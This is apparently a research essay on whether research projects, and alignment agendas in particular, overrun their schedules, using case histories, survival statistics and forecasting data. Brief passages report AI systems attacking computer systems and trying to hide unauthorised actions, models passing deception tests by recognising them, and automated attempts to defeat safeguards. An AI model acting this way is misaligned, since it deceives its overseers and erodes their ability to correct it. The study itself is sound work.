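The British trials are evidence against denialism, the view that oversight neutralises the effects of optimism. Public funders had reviewed the trials' applications, yet more than half of the trials still needed an extension. Reviewers may not even ask for the relevant evidence. Zakeri and colleagues found no rationale for the size of the expected benefit in 77% of the cancer trials they evaluated.

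Scientists' predictions can improve. The planned benefits in cancer trials, for example, have become more realistic. In trials that found no significant benefit, the observed hazard ratio was typically 1.86 times the planned one in 1955–2006 and 1.30 times in 2007–2017. But in the astrophysicists' log, nine months of feedback hardly changed how often the group finished on time. Planning methods may help. Meadows and Marquis cite a study of 37 government development projects in which 40% of those using PERT, a technique for mapping tasks and their dependencies, had overruns, compared with 71% of the others. The sample is small, though, and better-run laboratories may have been more likely to use PERT.

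Funders can also plan more accurately without making investigators less optimistic, by using the base rate for similar trials instead of an investigator's stated confidence.

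## Do overrun statistics from engineering apply to open-ended research?

Overrun statistics from engineering can help estimate how late a research project will finish if it succeeds, but not whether it will succeed. Unlike a clinical trial, which has a protocol and a planned end, open-ended research starts from a question that may have no answer, or none that available methods can find.

### The case for using engineering data

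Researchers have the same psychology as other planners. The trial leaders who were far too confident about their closing dates made much the same mistake as students predicting when they would finish a thesis. Researchers also have similar incentives, since a scientist competing for a grant gains by promising quick results, as does a contractor bidding to build an aircraft.

Errors also grew with novelty in both weapon programmes and process plants, so we might expect research to run later still. Marshall and Meckling studied only what they called operational development, which turns ideas that have passed experimental tests into useful equipment. This included developing a jet aircraft but not the first jet engine. They said in a note that they left out basic and exploratory research to keep the study manageable, not because it was less uncertain. They added that one could make a long list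 of new ideas whose potential the best experts had failed to foresee. They gave no figures for such work, but their note is a reason not to treat their average overrun of about 50% as an upper limit for research.

The most direct comparison of research with development, based on Lichtenberg's records from defence contractors, suggests that forecasts of duration are only slightly less reliable for basic research. The difference was statistically clear only when Lichtenberg grouped basic research with early concept studies and compared them with everything else. The records cover only finished projects, so the comparison leaves out any that were abandoned.

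### The case against

Builders almost always finish a bridge. Even ambitious weapons can almost always reach their promised performance given enough time and money because, as Marshall and Meckling observed, proposed weapons seldom violate physical laws. We can't assume that researchers could answer an arbitrary research question, even with unlimited time and money.

The question may also change as people study it. If a team sets out to explain one phenomenon and ends up explaining another, dividing the actual duration by the original estimate compares two different projects. If another team answers the question first, the original project never finishes, even though the answer is known.

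Surprises can also make research faster. Unexpected problems in a chemical plant usually add equipment and work, whereas a new idea in mathematics can shorten a proof by hundreds of pages. Overrun ratios may therefore vary more in both directions for research than for engineering, with some projects finishing well ahead of schedule.

### Separating lateness from failure

One formula combines the chance of success with the time that success would take:

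P(success by time t) = p × F(t/T)

Here p is the chance that the project ever succeeds, T is its estimated duration, and F is the distribution of overrun ratios among successful projects. For example, F(1.5) is the share of successful projects that took no more than 1.5 times their estimate. The formula follows from the definition of conditional probability, because succeeding by time t requires both succeeding at all and doing so by then.

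For a bridge, p is close to 1 and nearly all the uncertainty is in F. A correction factor adjusts the forecast for overruns in F but leaves p unchanged. Suppose the median successful project takes 1.5 times its estimate and p is 0.4. The chance of success by the corrected date is then 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%. Allowing more time can't raise the chance above 40%, so there is no date by which success is more likely than not.

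Statistics on finished projects can't provide p, because every project in them succeeded. Suppose one laboratory completes nine of its ten projects and another completes two of ten, and all the completed projects take 1.5 times their estimates. A database of finished projects would give both laboratories the same correction factor and wouldn't show that the second fails far more often.

Delay is also worse news for a research project than for a bridge. If a project is still unfinished at a time when a share F of successful projects would have finished, the chance that it will ever succeed falls to

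p(1 − F) / (1 − pF)

If F is 0.8, a bridge with an initial p of 0.99 still has a 95% chance of completion, while a research project with an initial p of 0.5 has only a 17% chance. The drop is smaller in fields where successful projects often run extremely late, because F is lower at the same date.

### Projects with no final duration

When a project is still under way, statisticians call its duration censored, because they know only the minimum. Counting the project as finished today, or leaving it out, makes the record look better than it is.

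The usual remedy is the Kaplan–Meier method, which uses each project for as long as its record lasts. Suppose a funder has five projects, each estimated at two years. Three finished after two, three and five years, and the other two are still running after four and six years. The finished projects have a median of three years, an overrun ratio of 1.5. The method instead goes through the finishes in order:

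- At two years, one of five projects finishes, which leaves 80% unfinished.
- At three years, one of the remaining four finishes, which leaves 80% × 3/4 = 60%.
- At five years, only two projects have records that long, and one of them finishes, which leaves 60% × 1/2 = 30%.

More than half the projects are unfinished until year five, so the estimated median is five years and the ratio is 2.5. The data can't show whether the remaining 30% will finish late or never. To estimate p, the funder would have to follow the projects until well after the last success, which for basic research could take decades.

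The method also assumes that projects whose records end early would have gone like the others. This is reasonable for a project still running when the study ends, but not for one its team abandoned, because teams tend to abandon the projects that look hardest. Lichtenberg describes an economic model in which a firm may do best to drop a project once it learns the work is harder than it believed. If the team in the example had abandoned its project at four years, the funder should count it as permanently unfinished, which would raise the unfinished share at five years from 30% to 40%.

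A project that stops because a rival has solved the problem is harder to classify. It counts as a failure in the team's own record, but someone who needs the result cares about the probability that anyone will find it, which can be much higher than the probability that a particular team will.

### Four histories with dated forecasts

Past scientific forecasts show how these problems arise in practice. ITER, in the second row, is an international fusion reactor under construction in France.

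| Project | Forecast | Result | Overrun ratio | Method at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled fusion | 1955: within 20 years | Laser experiment in 2022 | 3.4 | Unknown |
| ITER | First plasma in 2018, eight years after construction began | Still under construction in July 2026 | At least 2.0 | Known, but untested at this scale |
| Human Genome Project | 1990: about 15 years | 12.5 years | 0.8 | Known in outline |
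| Formal proof of the Kepler conjecture | 2003: 20 person-years | About 20 person-years | About 1.0 (effort only) | Mostly known |
| Gravitational waves | 1981: detection by 2000 | Detection in 2015 | 1.8 | Known in principle |

We can't estimate p for research in general from these cases. People remember most of them because they succeeded, and nobody keeps a comparable list of failures.

### Controlled fusion

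In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha told a United Nations conference that scientists would find a way to release fusion energy in a controlled manner within two decades. Nobody then knew how to keep a fuel hot and dense enough for long enough. The ratio of 3.4 in the table is based on the forecast coming true in December 2022, when an American laboratory got more energy out of a fuel pellet than its lasers had delivered to it. But the lasers had drawn about a hundred times as much energy from the grid as the pellet released, so the forecast still hasn't come true if it is taken to mean generating electricity.

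ITER is a tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber that confines hot gas with magnets. Physicists had built many smaller tokamaks before ITER's construction began in 2010. According to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026), ITER's council moved the date for first plasma from 2018 to 2025, and a plan announced in 2024 schedules fusion between deuterium nuclei for 2035. Because that milestone is more advanced than first plasma, comparing 2035 with 2018 would exaggerate the delay.

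ITER's delay so far is in construction, since the experiment that should show whether fusion works on this scale hasn't begun. In July 2026, though, builders installed the sixth of nine similar sections of the chamber almost six months early, and ITER's managers credited what they had learned from the previous ones. Even if everything works, ITER won't generate electricity. In *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market*, Feore (2026) reports that the European Commission wants regulations, industry and finance ready for commercial fusion plants by 2034, and that this date isn't a target for producing power.

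### The Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project set out to read the roughly three billion chemical letters of human DNA, which no one could yet do at an acceptable cost. The National Research Council's *Mapping and Sequencing the Human Genome* (1988) concluded that the necessary capabilities did not yet exist, but that "the broad outlines of how they could be developed are clear". It recommended pilot projects that could each improve scale or efficiency five- to tenfold, and advised against building large sequencing centres until the technology improved.

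The American plan, the NIH and U.S. Department of Energy's *Understanding Our Genetic Inheritance* (1990), projected that the work would take about 15 years and cost $200 million a year. One of its first goals was to cut the cost of sequencing to $0.50 per letter. By November 2002 the cost was below $0.09, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Research Goals*. The planners had replaced their first five-year plan in 1993 because progress was faster than expected. NHGRI's *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003) announced that the project had finished two and a half years early and had cost $2.7 billion instead of the expected $3 billion.

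So a research project can finish early even when it depends on technology that doesn't exist at the start. It helped that progress was easy to measure and that many laboratories could sequence different pieces at once. The planners may also have chosen a cautious date, although many scientists at the time thought it was too ambitious.

The early finish also depends on what counts as finished. The final goals required only 95% of the gene-containing part of the sequence, and the project delivered 99%. It left almost 400 gaps that the technology of 2003 couldn't reliably read. The National Research Council had described the ultimate goal as the complete sequence, which researchers didn't publish until 2022, with the Y chromosome following a year later. Reaching that goal took 31.5 years instead of 15, a ratio of 2.1.

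### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 the astronomer Johannes Kepler claimed that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Proving this was a discovery problem. The mathematician László Fejes Tóth described a detailed strategy in 1953 that nobody could carry out at the time. Hales (2024) recalls in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that he devoted all his efforts to the problem from January 1994, partly because he had learned the year before of a reliable way to prove inequalities by computer. Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in August 1998. Others had claimed proofs that turned out to be wrong, so a database of announcements would have counted several false successes.

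Twelve referees spent years checking the 1998 proof but gave up before they could certify it. So in January 2003 Hales launched a project to produce a formal proof, in which a computer checks every logical step back to the axioms. This project was much closer to engineering, because the team had a proof and the software to check it. Szpiro (2006), in *Proving the Proof*, reports that Hales expected the work to take 20 person-years. Hales, Harrison and colleagues (2009), in *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture*, still estimated 20 and thought the project was about half complete. One version of *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* dates the completion to 10 August 2014, and Hales later estimated the total effort at about 20 person-years.

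This forecast was remarkably good if the final figure is right. But the final figure is also an estimate, and the original one may have influenced Hales. The forecast also covered only effort, not calendar time. The project took more than 11 years, and Szpiro reported no finishing date, only that a result was probably several years away.

In 2009 the team distinguished the predictable parts of the work from the rest. Mathematicians already understood how to formalise ordinary mathematics, so the team considered it "safe to predict" that it could formalise that part, and hoped to estimate the effort reasonably accurately. There had been real doubts about whether the computer calculations could be formalised at all.

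Even so, the method changed during the project. As Hales added detail for the formal version, the text grew to nearly 600 pages and he feared it would reach 1,000. In 2007 an outsider, Christian Marchal, published a new way to divide up the space around the balls, which no task list from 2003 could have included. It made the text much shorter but the calculations longer.

The project could also have failed if the 1998 proof had contained a fatal error. Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015) report in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* that the original proof contained hundreds of small errors and a more significant one in the argument for its most difficult step, but all of them could be repaired.

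### Gravitational waves

Gravitational waves are tiny ripples in space that Albert Einstein predicted in 1916. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber claimed to have detected them with aluminium cylinders, but other groups couldn't reproduce the result. In 1972 Rainer Weiss worked out how lasers could measure the waves and which sources of noise would interfere. In 1981 the physicist Kip Thorne bet the astrophysicist Jeremiah Ostriker that someone would detect the waves by 2000.

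Thorne lost the bet. The American observatory LIGO ran its first detectors from 2002 to 2010 and detected no gravitational waves. After a major upgrade, it detected waves from two colliding black holes in September 2015, about 34 years after the bet instead of 19.

The method was known in principle in 1981, but the detectors had to measure changes in length far smaller than a proton, and nobody had built anything nearly that sensitive. Nobody knew how often detectable collisions happened, either. If they had been much rarer, the same instrument could have worked perfectly and found nothing for years, so a schedule for building a detector doesn't predict when it will detect something. A bet is also weaker evidence than a project plan, because people may bet partly for fun.

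Of the five forecasts, the one made without a known method missed by the most. We would expect that, but five hand-picked forecasts can't establish a rule, and ITER ran late even with a known method.

### Which alignment work resembles engineering?

Building an evaluation, a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do, mostly resembles engineering. A team writes tasks, a scoring method and the software to run them, and it usually knows from the start that it can deliver all three. Many tasks are alike, so the team gets faster with practice, and earlier evaluations provide a reference class. However, a finished evaluation may not measure what its builders intended. A team can complete a test for deception on schedule without knowing whether a model passed because it is honest or because it recognised the test. Showing that the test is valid may be an open research problem.

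Applying a known method to larger models also looks like engineering, because the method already works and the remaining tasks are mostly data, computing and software. But when the builders of the Circored plant ran a new process at full scale, they faced a year of problems they had not listed. An AI method may also stop working altogether on larger models. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers works only while people can judge those answers. Scaling is therefore engineering as long as the new model is similar to those on which the method has worked. For less similar models, a forecaster should allow for a p well below 1.

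Developing a theory of which goals a model will acquire in training, or a reliable way to detect hidden intentions, is closer to discovery. Nobody can list all the tasks involved, and some versions of these problems may have no solution. Researchers also don't agree on what would count as a solution, whereas mathematicians always knew what a proof of Kepler's conjecture had to show.

This comparison has limits. Much of the daily work in such an agenda is ordinary experiments, and a team can estimate how long these will take from past ones. Several groups can try different approaches. Developers may need only a method that works well enough, not a complete theory, so the chance of a useful result can be much higher than the chance of reaching the stated goal.

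For agendas between these extremes, a practical test drawn from the genome project is whether the researchers can outline how they would develop the missing capability and measure whether they are getting closer. The genome planners could do both, using the cost per letter as their measure. If an alignment team can do both, engineering statistics are a reasonable starting point for its schedule, with a wide range. If it can't, a corrected finishing date will mislead readers unless the team also states its chance of ever succeeding.

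A record of alignment projects would need to include agendas that teams set aside. When Anthropic's interpretability team moved from its long-term agenda towards work that would bring benefits sooner, the original agenda got no completion date, so a list of finished projects would omit it.

Most research agendas mix engineering with discovery. A forecaster can use past overruns to estimate how long the engineering steps will take, and separately estimate each discovery step's chance of success. The agenda can't be more likely to succeed than the least likely step it depends on.

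## Are alignment researchers too optimistic about their own agendas?

There is too little public evidence to tell whether alignment researchers underestimate how long their own agendas will take. The two best-known goals with target dates are due in 2027, some older agendas had no target dates, and most of the goals that can already be judged are small.

### What a measurement needs

To measure optimism, a researcher needs a dated forecast, a goal that an outsider can check, a known result, and a sample that wasn't chosen for its failures. The last requirement is easy to overlook. Suppose half of 100 projects finish late, and people remember 40% of the late ones but only 10% of the rest. They will remember 20 projects that finished late and five that finished on time, so 80% of the projects they list from memory will be late ones.

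A team that misses a date may still be working towards the same goal, or it may have given up, changed the goal, or lost its staff or money. Only a project that eventually reaches its original goal has an overrun ratio. The other projects are useful for estimating the chance of success.

### OpenAI's four-year goal

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI formed a team to work on aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) says the team aimed to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years", or by July 2027. The team planned to build a trustworthy AI system about as good at alignment research as a human, then use it to solve the rest of the problem, according to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview with one of the team's two leaders.

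OpenAI promised the work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. It called the goal "incredibly ambitious" and said it might fail, but gave no probability of success. It defined success as producing evidence and arguments that convinced the machine-learning and safety communities that the problem was solved. That is a higher standard than most research plans set, although honest judges could still disagree about whether those communities were convinced.

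OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted about ten months, or 22% of the planned time. Its co-leaders, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, both left in May 2024, and Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Popular Science reported the end of the project in *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. By August, Fortune (2024) had named eight more researchers who had left the company. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites sources who said that the company never delivered that computing power.

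This is a loss of staff and resources, so we can't calculate an overrun ratio from it. The goal isn't due until July 2027, and OpenAI had said it expected many of its teams to contribute. But success by then looks very unlikely. In December 2026, Lindsey still described AI systems that had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

How strongly the episode suggests over-optimism depends on what the forecast assumed. Suppose the team's leaders had privately put their chance of success at 40% if they kept their staff and computing power and 5% if they didn't, with an 80% chance of keeping them. Their overall forecast would have been 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 5% = 33%. Losing the resources counts against the 80% but doesn't test the 40%, which is a judgement about the science. Anyone relying on the result needed both estimates to be right.

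Zvi Mowshowitz, an outside commentator, made a similar mistake in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*. He was deeply sceptical of the technical plan but praised the computing power as a "real and meaningful commitment". OpenAI did not keep that commitment, so the plan never got a full test. He could have seen this risk in a record of past agendas, which would have included some that lost their funding.

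### Interpretability by 2027

Another prominent goal concerns interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

Anthropic's goal of succeeding by 2027 could mean before the year begins or before it ends, which allows either 20 or 32 months. If Anthropic succeeds in December 2027, the work will have taken 1.6 times as long as planned on the first reading and will have finished on schedule on the second.

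In the same essay, Amodei says he would "bet strongly" that interpretability will become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years, that is, between 2030 and 2035. This is closer to a forecast than the 2027 date, which is a target. If a reliable tool arrives in 2031, Anthropic will have missed its target by years, but Amodei will have won his bet. He also feared that extremely capable AI could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, so the target may reflect when Anthropic would need the tool more than how long the work should take.

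At the start of December 2026, the goal was partly met at best. Lindsey reported that tools for translating a model's internal activity into text were becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic uses, but weren't yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence. Anthropic will probably miss the date on the stricter reading, though the looser reading gives it another year.

Judging whether the goal was met would be hard even after the deadline, because nobody has a complete list of a model's problems. One approach is to plant a problem and see whether investigators find it. Amodei describes such an exercise, in which several teams succeeded and some made good use of interpretability tools. Another approach is to compare interpretability with ordinary testing. If ordinary testing finds 40 problems in a model and an interpretability team, working separately, finds 26 of them, the team's detection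 rate is 65%. But this rate leaves out problems that ordinary testing misses, such as well-hidden deception, which are a large part of the reason for wanting interpretability.

### When a team changes its goal

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. It moved towards work with earlier benefits partly because full understanding had, according to Lindsey, proved difficult. The need for interpretability had also grown, because newer models solve more problems without writing down their reasoning and Anthropic had to investigate actual cases of misbehaviour.

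A team at Google DeepMind had made a similar change a year earlier, moving from what *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* calls "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems whose solutions the team could test on current models. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, gave one reason in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). He said that a simple technique for steering a model's internal activity had worked better than complex methods in Anthropic's work on whether a model knows it is being tested.

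Two leading teams reduced their emphasis on full understanding within about a year. This is some evidence that researchers had expected it to be easier or more useful than it was. The evidence is weaker than it would be if the teams had changed course independently, because they read each other's work and faced the same fast-improving models. A team may also drop a feasible goal because another is more urgent, which doesn't necessarily mean it forecast badly.

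It also isn't settled whether models can be fully understood. Many researchers thought models packed unrelated concepts into the same neurons, which would make the neurons very hard to study directly. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the classic evidence for this. Almost no neurons in the last layer of one early image model could be interpreted, but 99–100% could after ordinary improvements to the model's design, with no change in its size or training data. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and being able to interpret neurons is still far from having a reliable test for deception. But if the hypothesis is right, part of the field had become too pessimistic about this agenda.

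### Plans without a deadline

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, reported at the end of 2020 that research directions it had begun in 2017 had progressed more slowly than it had hoped, and its leaders began to look for more promising approaches. This is direct evidence that some alignment researchers expected too much, but "slower than hoped" includes no date, so it can't be used to calculate a ratio of actual to expected time. Groups that quietly stop mentioning an agenda leave no such evidence, so a record built from public statements will make candid groups like MIRI look the most optimistic.

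Regular updates are easier to use. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, published a research programme called *The Plan* in 2021 and has posted yearly updates to it. Where such a series includes estimates of the time remaining, it can reveal a delay long before the work is due. Suppose a researcher expects to need ten more years and, a year later, expects to need nine and a half. The finishing date has moved back by six months in a year. If it keeps moving at that rate, the work will take

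10 / (1 − 0.5) = 20 years

from the first estimate. The calculation assumes that the goal stays the same, so anyone scoring the updates would have to check for changes in the goal as well as the date.

### Goals with known results

The most complete public record comes from Anthropic, which keeps a list of dated safety goals and an archive of those it has finished or changed. The list includes both successes and failures, so nobody has picked the cases to make a point. Six goals from 2026 have a completion date. The times below run from the day Anthropic set each goal. Two are maximums, because Anthropic says only that it had finished those goals by a certain day.

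| Goal | Days allowed | Days taken | Overrun ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find ways past safeguards at least as well as bug-bounty participants | 316 | 229 | 0.72 |
| Write an internal report on data retention | 41 | 38 | 0.93 |
| Build a prototype that traces outputs to a particular model | 181 | 181 | 1.00 |
| Choose and begin one to three ambitious security projects | 41 | 42 at most | 1.02 |
| Publish policy proposals | 132 | 139 at most | 1.05 |
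| List the parts and costs of a highly secure workplace | 43 | 181 | 4.21 |

The median ratio is 1.01 and the mean is 1.49. As with the pipelines, the typical project was on time and a very late one raised the average.

The late project was delayed mainly because Anthropic moved its resources to more urgent security work and postponed the target date from May to September. Measured from the new date, the ratio is 1.0. Anthropic had also said in February that each security project should answer its main questions within six months of starting, and by that standard the project was roughly on time. However, the team built working prototypes but gave little attention to physical security, so the project differed somewhat from the one first described.

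The goal Anthropic met early is the most impressive, because the company described it as a research problem whose progress might be hard to predict. Anthropic compared its automated system with entrants in its bug bounties, using eight questions and three versions of its safeguards. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

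The six goals concern security, misuse and policy, so none is really an alignment research goal. The only archived goal from the alignment part of the list was to train and test Anthropic's model Claude more systematically against Claude's Constitution, a public description of how the company wants it to behave. It was due on 1 October 2026, and Anthropic retired it on 19 October with mixed results. The company had kept the document up to date, and interpretability had become an important part of its assessments. But it had tested its arguments less thoroughly than intended, and had stopped routinely reviewing samples of its training data because the reviews found nothing that existing checks had missed. The goal would count as unmet if scored as a whole, even though most of its parts would count as done.

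These results are weak evidence about long agendas. Anthropic chose the goals, judged the results itself and can change the list at any time. It also says it publishes the goals partly as a "forcing function" to get many departments to work together, so public goals may get more attention than private ones and finish sooner. Five more goals are due between 15 December 2026 and 1 July 2027, which will nearly double the sample, but the list currently has no dated goal under its alignment heading.

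### Surveys and funders' forecasts

Surveys could provide evidence before any results are in, because some forecasts can't all be right. Suppose five teams each give their own approach a 40% chance of being the first to solve the same problem. Only one can be first, so the chances can't add up to more than 100%, but these add up to 200%. The teams' average estimate is therefore at least twice as high as it should be.

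A survey in which researchers simply rate their own approach above others is harder to interpret. People choose to work on what they think is promising, which creates a selection effect like the one for low bids on software projects. Suppose there are five agendas, each with a true 20% chance of success, and a researcher is equally likely to judge each one's chance to be 10%, 20% or 30%. These judgements are unbiased, but if the researcher joins the agenda with the highest rating, its rating will average about 29%, compared with 18% for the other four. The chosen agenda's rating is too high even though the researcher didn't favour it and didn't change any estimates after joining.

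Alignment researchers don't seem optimistic about the field as a whole. In a 2024 survey by AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, few alignment researchers thought the field was on track to solve alignment before AI reached human level. But a researcher can be pessimistic about the field's progress and still underestimate how long their own project will take.

In a 2022 review, Open Philanthropy, a large American funder of alignment research, scored 743 predictions its staff had made about grants. The average Brier score was about 0.22, slightly better than always answering 50%. The clinical trial leaders did far worse at predicting their closing dates, although their questions were different and may have been harder. The review covers grants in many fields, and the forecasts came from the funder's staff, so we can't use it to judge whether grant recipients in alignment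 were too optimistic. It does show that a funder can collect and score hundreds of forecasts as part of its normal work.

### Reasons to expect more bias, or less

Selection affects organisations as well as individuals. People who start an alignment team believe its approach can work, and the founders of a new agenda have usually rejected the alternatives. They may be right about the approach, but a team of people who share that belief has fewer members who will question its schedule.

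Public plans also serve to raise money and attract staff, which gives a writer a reason to describe success as close enough to be worth pursuing. OpenAI's announcement was partly a job advertisement, telling machine-learning experts that the problem was tractable and that they could make enormous contributions. Amodei's essay likewise asked scientists to join the field and governments to help give it time.

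But alignment researchers can also have an incentive to be pessimistic. They often argue that their work is urgent because the problem is hard and time is short, and promising an easy solution would weaken that argument. Leike said in 2023 that nobody knew how to align a system vastly smarter than humans, while he was leading a team that had four years to work out how. He thought aligning the next generation of models would be much easier and might be enough.

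Few deadlines in alignment research are binding. A contractor who delivers an aircraft late may lose money, but a company that misses a research goal can usually drop it without penalty, which makes it easier to announce an optimistic date. Companies also have less reason to misrepresent their dates, because they don't win contracts by promising to understand neural networks sooner than a rival. Grant applicants do have that incentive, since they compete for limited money.

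Alignment researchers are unusually willing to state probabilities and criticise one another's plans in public. This should help them avoid over-optimism, provided they forecast their own work and later check those forecasts. But someone can become well calibrated on elections by scoring hundreds of forecasts and still learn little about five-year research agendas, because one person sees so few of them finish.

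I've found no good way to weigh these reasons against each other without data.

### A study that could settle it

The existing evidence gives reason to suspect that alignment researchers are too optimistic about their own agendas, mostly because other planners are too optimistic about theirs. It doesn't establish that alignment researchers are biased, or by how much. One or more funders could find out within about three years.

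A test of whether alignment researchers are too optimistic would cover every alignment grant that began in a given period, including those that produced nothing. Each team would privately state a milestone that an outsider could check, its P50 and P80 dates, and the chance of ever reaching it. Milestones six to 24 months away would give results soon enough to be useful. Someone outside the team would review the wording before work began and reject vague goals such as "make progress on deception". The team would also say whether the milestone was mostly engineering or discovery.

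The main test would be whether half of all the milestones are complete by their P50 dates, as they should be if the dates are unbiased. This works for unfinished and abandoned projects too, since both count as incomplete on that date. Teams therefore have to allow for the possibility of failure when they set a P50, and a team that gives itself less than a 50% chance of ever succeeding should answer "never" and be analysed separately.

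If the true completion rate were 35% rather than 50%, the study would need about 85 independent projects to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. If the rate were 30%, 47 would be enough. Several projects from one team provide less information than the same number from different teams, because a change of management or a lost grant can delay them all.

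To learn whether alignment researchers are more optimistic than other scientists, the funders would need a comparison group, such as machine-learning grants of similar size and length. Detecting a difference between 35% and 50% would take roughly 170 projects in each group. A single funder might not have that many, but several could pool their records. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, for example, could contribute records from the many research teams in its Safeguarded AI programme, which aims to provide mathematical guarantees of safety.

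At each due date, judges who hadn't seen the forecasts would decide whether the team had reached the milestone. If it hadn't, they would record whether the team was still working on it, had given up or changed its goal, or had lost people or money. Funders would not use the forecasts in decisions about future grants, because applicants would then learn to pad their dates.

Researchers may still be more cautious when they know somebody will score their forecasts. The funders could check for this by also scoring old grant applications, which teams wrote without expecting to be scored. Two people would extract the dated goals from each application before looking up its results. Many applications will contain targets instead of forecasts, so they can't replace the new data. But if the old dates are much more optimistic than the new ones, the funders will know that scoring changed what people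 were willing to promise.

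## Does faster-than-expected AI progress argue against lengthening timelines?

Fast AI progress is a poor reason not to lengthen an alignment team's schedule. AI has often reached milestones before forecasters expected, but those forecasts concerned a whole field, while a schedule covers one team's work. The early milestones are better evidence of how soon alignment methods will be needed than of how soon they will be ready.

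### Benchmarks and the Mathematical Olympiad

In August 2021, the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, set up a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Forecasters predicted the best AI scores on four benchmarks, or standard tests, for June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The first year went as follows:

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
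|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (video recognition) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. The forecasters had not expected a MATH score of about 50% until June 2025, so progress they expected to take nearly four years took about eleven months.

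The MATH result came out on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, puts the previous record at about 7%, so if the question had closed a day earlier, the same forecast would have been too high. When progress comes in jumps, a forecast for a single date is a poor test of a forecaster. But a year later the record was 69.6%, compared with the 21% forecast for that date in 2021.

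Some forecasters adjusted quickly. Steinhardt made his own predictions in July 2022, and the results a year later fell at his 41st percentile for MATH and his 66th for MMLU, so he was slightly too high on MATH and slightly too low on MMLU. The MMLU result again fell far outside the Hypermind forecasters' range.

A larger test began in 2022, when 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events) took part in a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what later happened. For the scores AI reached on MATH, MMLU and a reading test called QuALITY, the experts' probabilities ranged from 21% to 44% and the superforecasters' from 7% to 20%. In July 2025, AI reached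 gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The experts had given that a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. Improvements in the same language models drove all four results, so they are not independent tests.

Recent forecasts have also been too low. In April and May 2026, the institute asked a panel of experts to predict the longest software task, measured by the time it takes a human, that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median answer of 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR had measured a new model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a similar miss on tasks that AI completes half the time. The forecaster deliberately guessed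 above the long-run trend in January 2026, but the guess soon looked too low.

### Famous mathematical problems and a research intern

The same panel considered much harder mathematics in August and September 2025. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports 277 experts' forecasts of whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. These are seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes in 2000. The median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

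In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved another, the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several proof-checkers the day after the announcement.

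The experts were less mistaken than their numbers suggest. A problem counts as solved only when the Clay institute accepts the solution, at least two years after publication, so nothing published in 2026 can count before 2028. The experts' 10% for 2027 was therefore too high, if anything. In *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he read the institute's rules and gave 2% for 2027, but 40% for 2030. The panel's 20% for 2030 does look too low, although some members may have doubted that the institute would act in time. The institute awarded its only earlier prize more than seven years after the solution was published.

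The reasons given for the low forecasts have proved less accurate than the forecasts themselves. Many sceptics on the panel wrote that such problems need deep new concepts and that existing kinds of AI could not supply them.

OpenAI also met a date it had set for itself. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that the company would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026). On 6 September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had one, which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The overrun ratio was about 1.0. But OpenAI chose the goal and measured the result itself. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour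 range had also needed at least one human intervention.

### Forecasts that were too early

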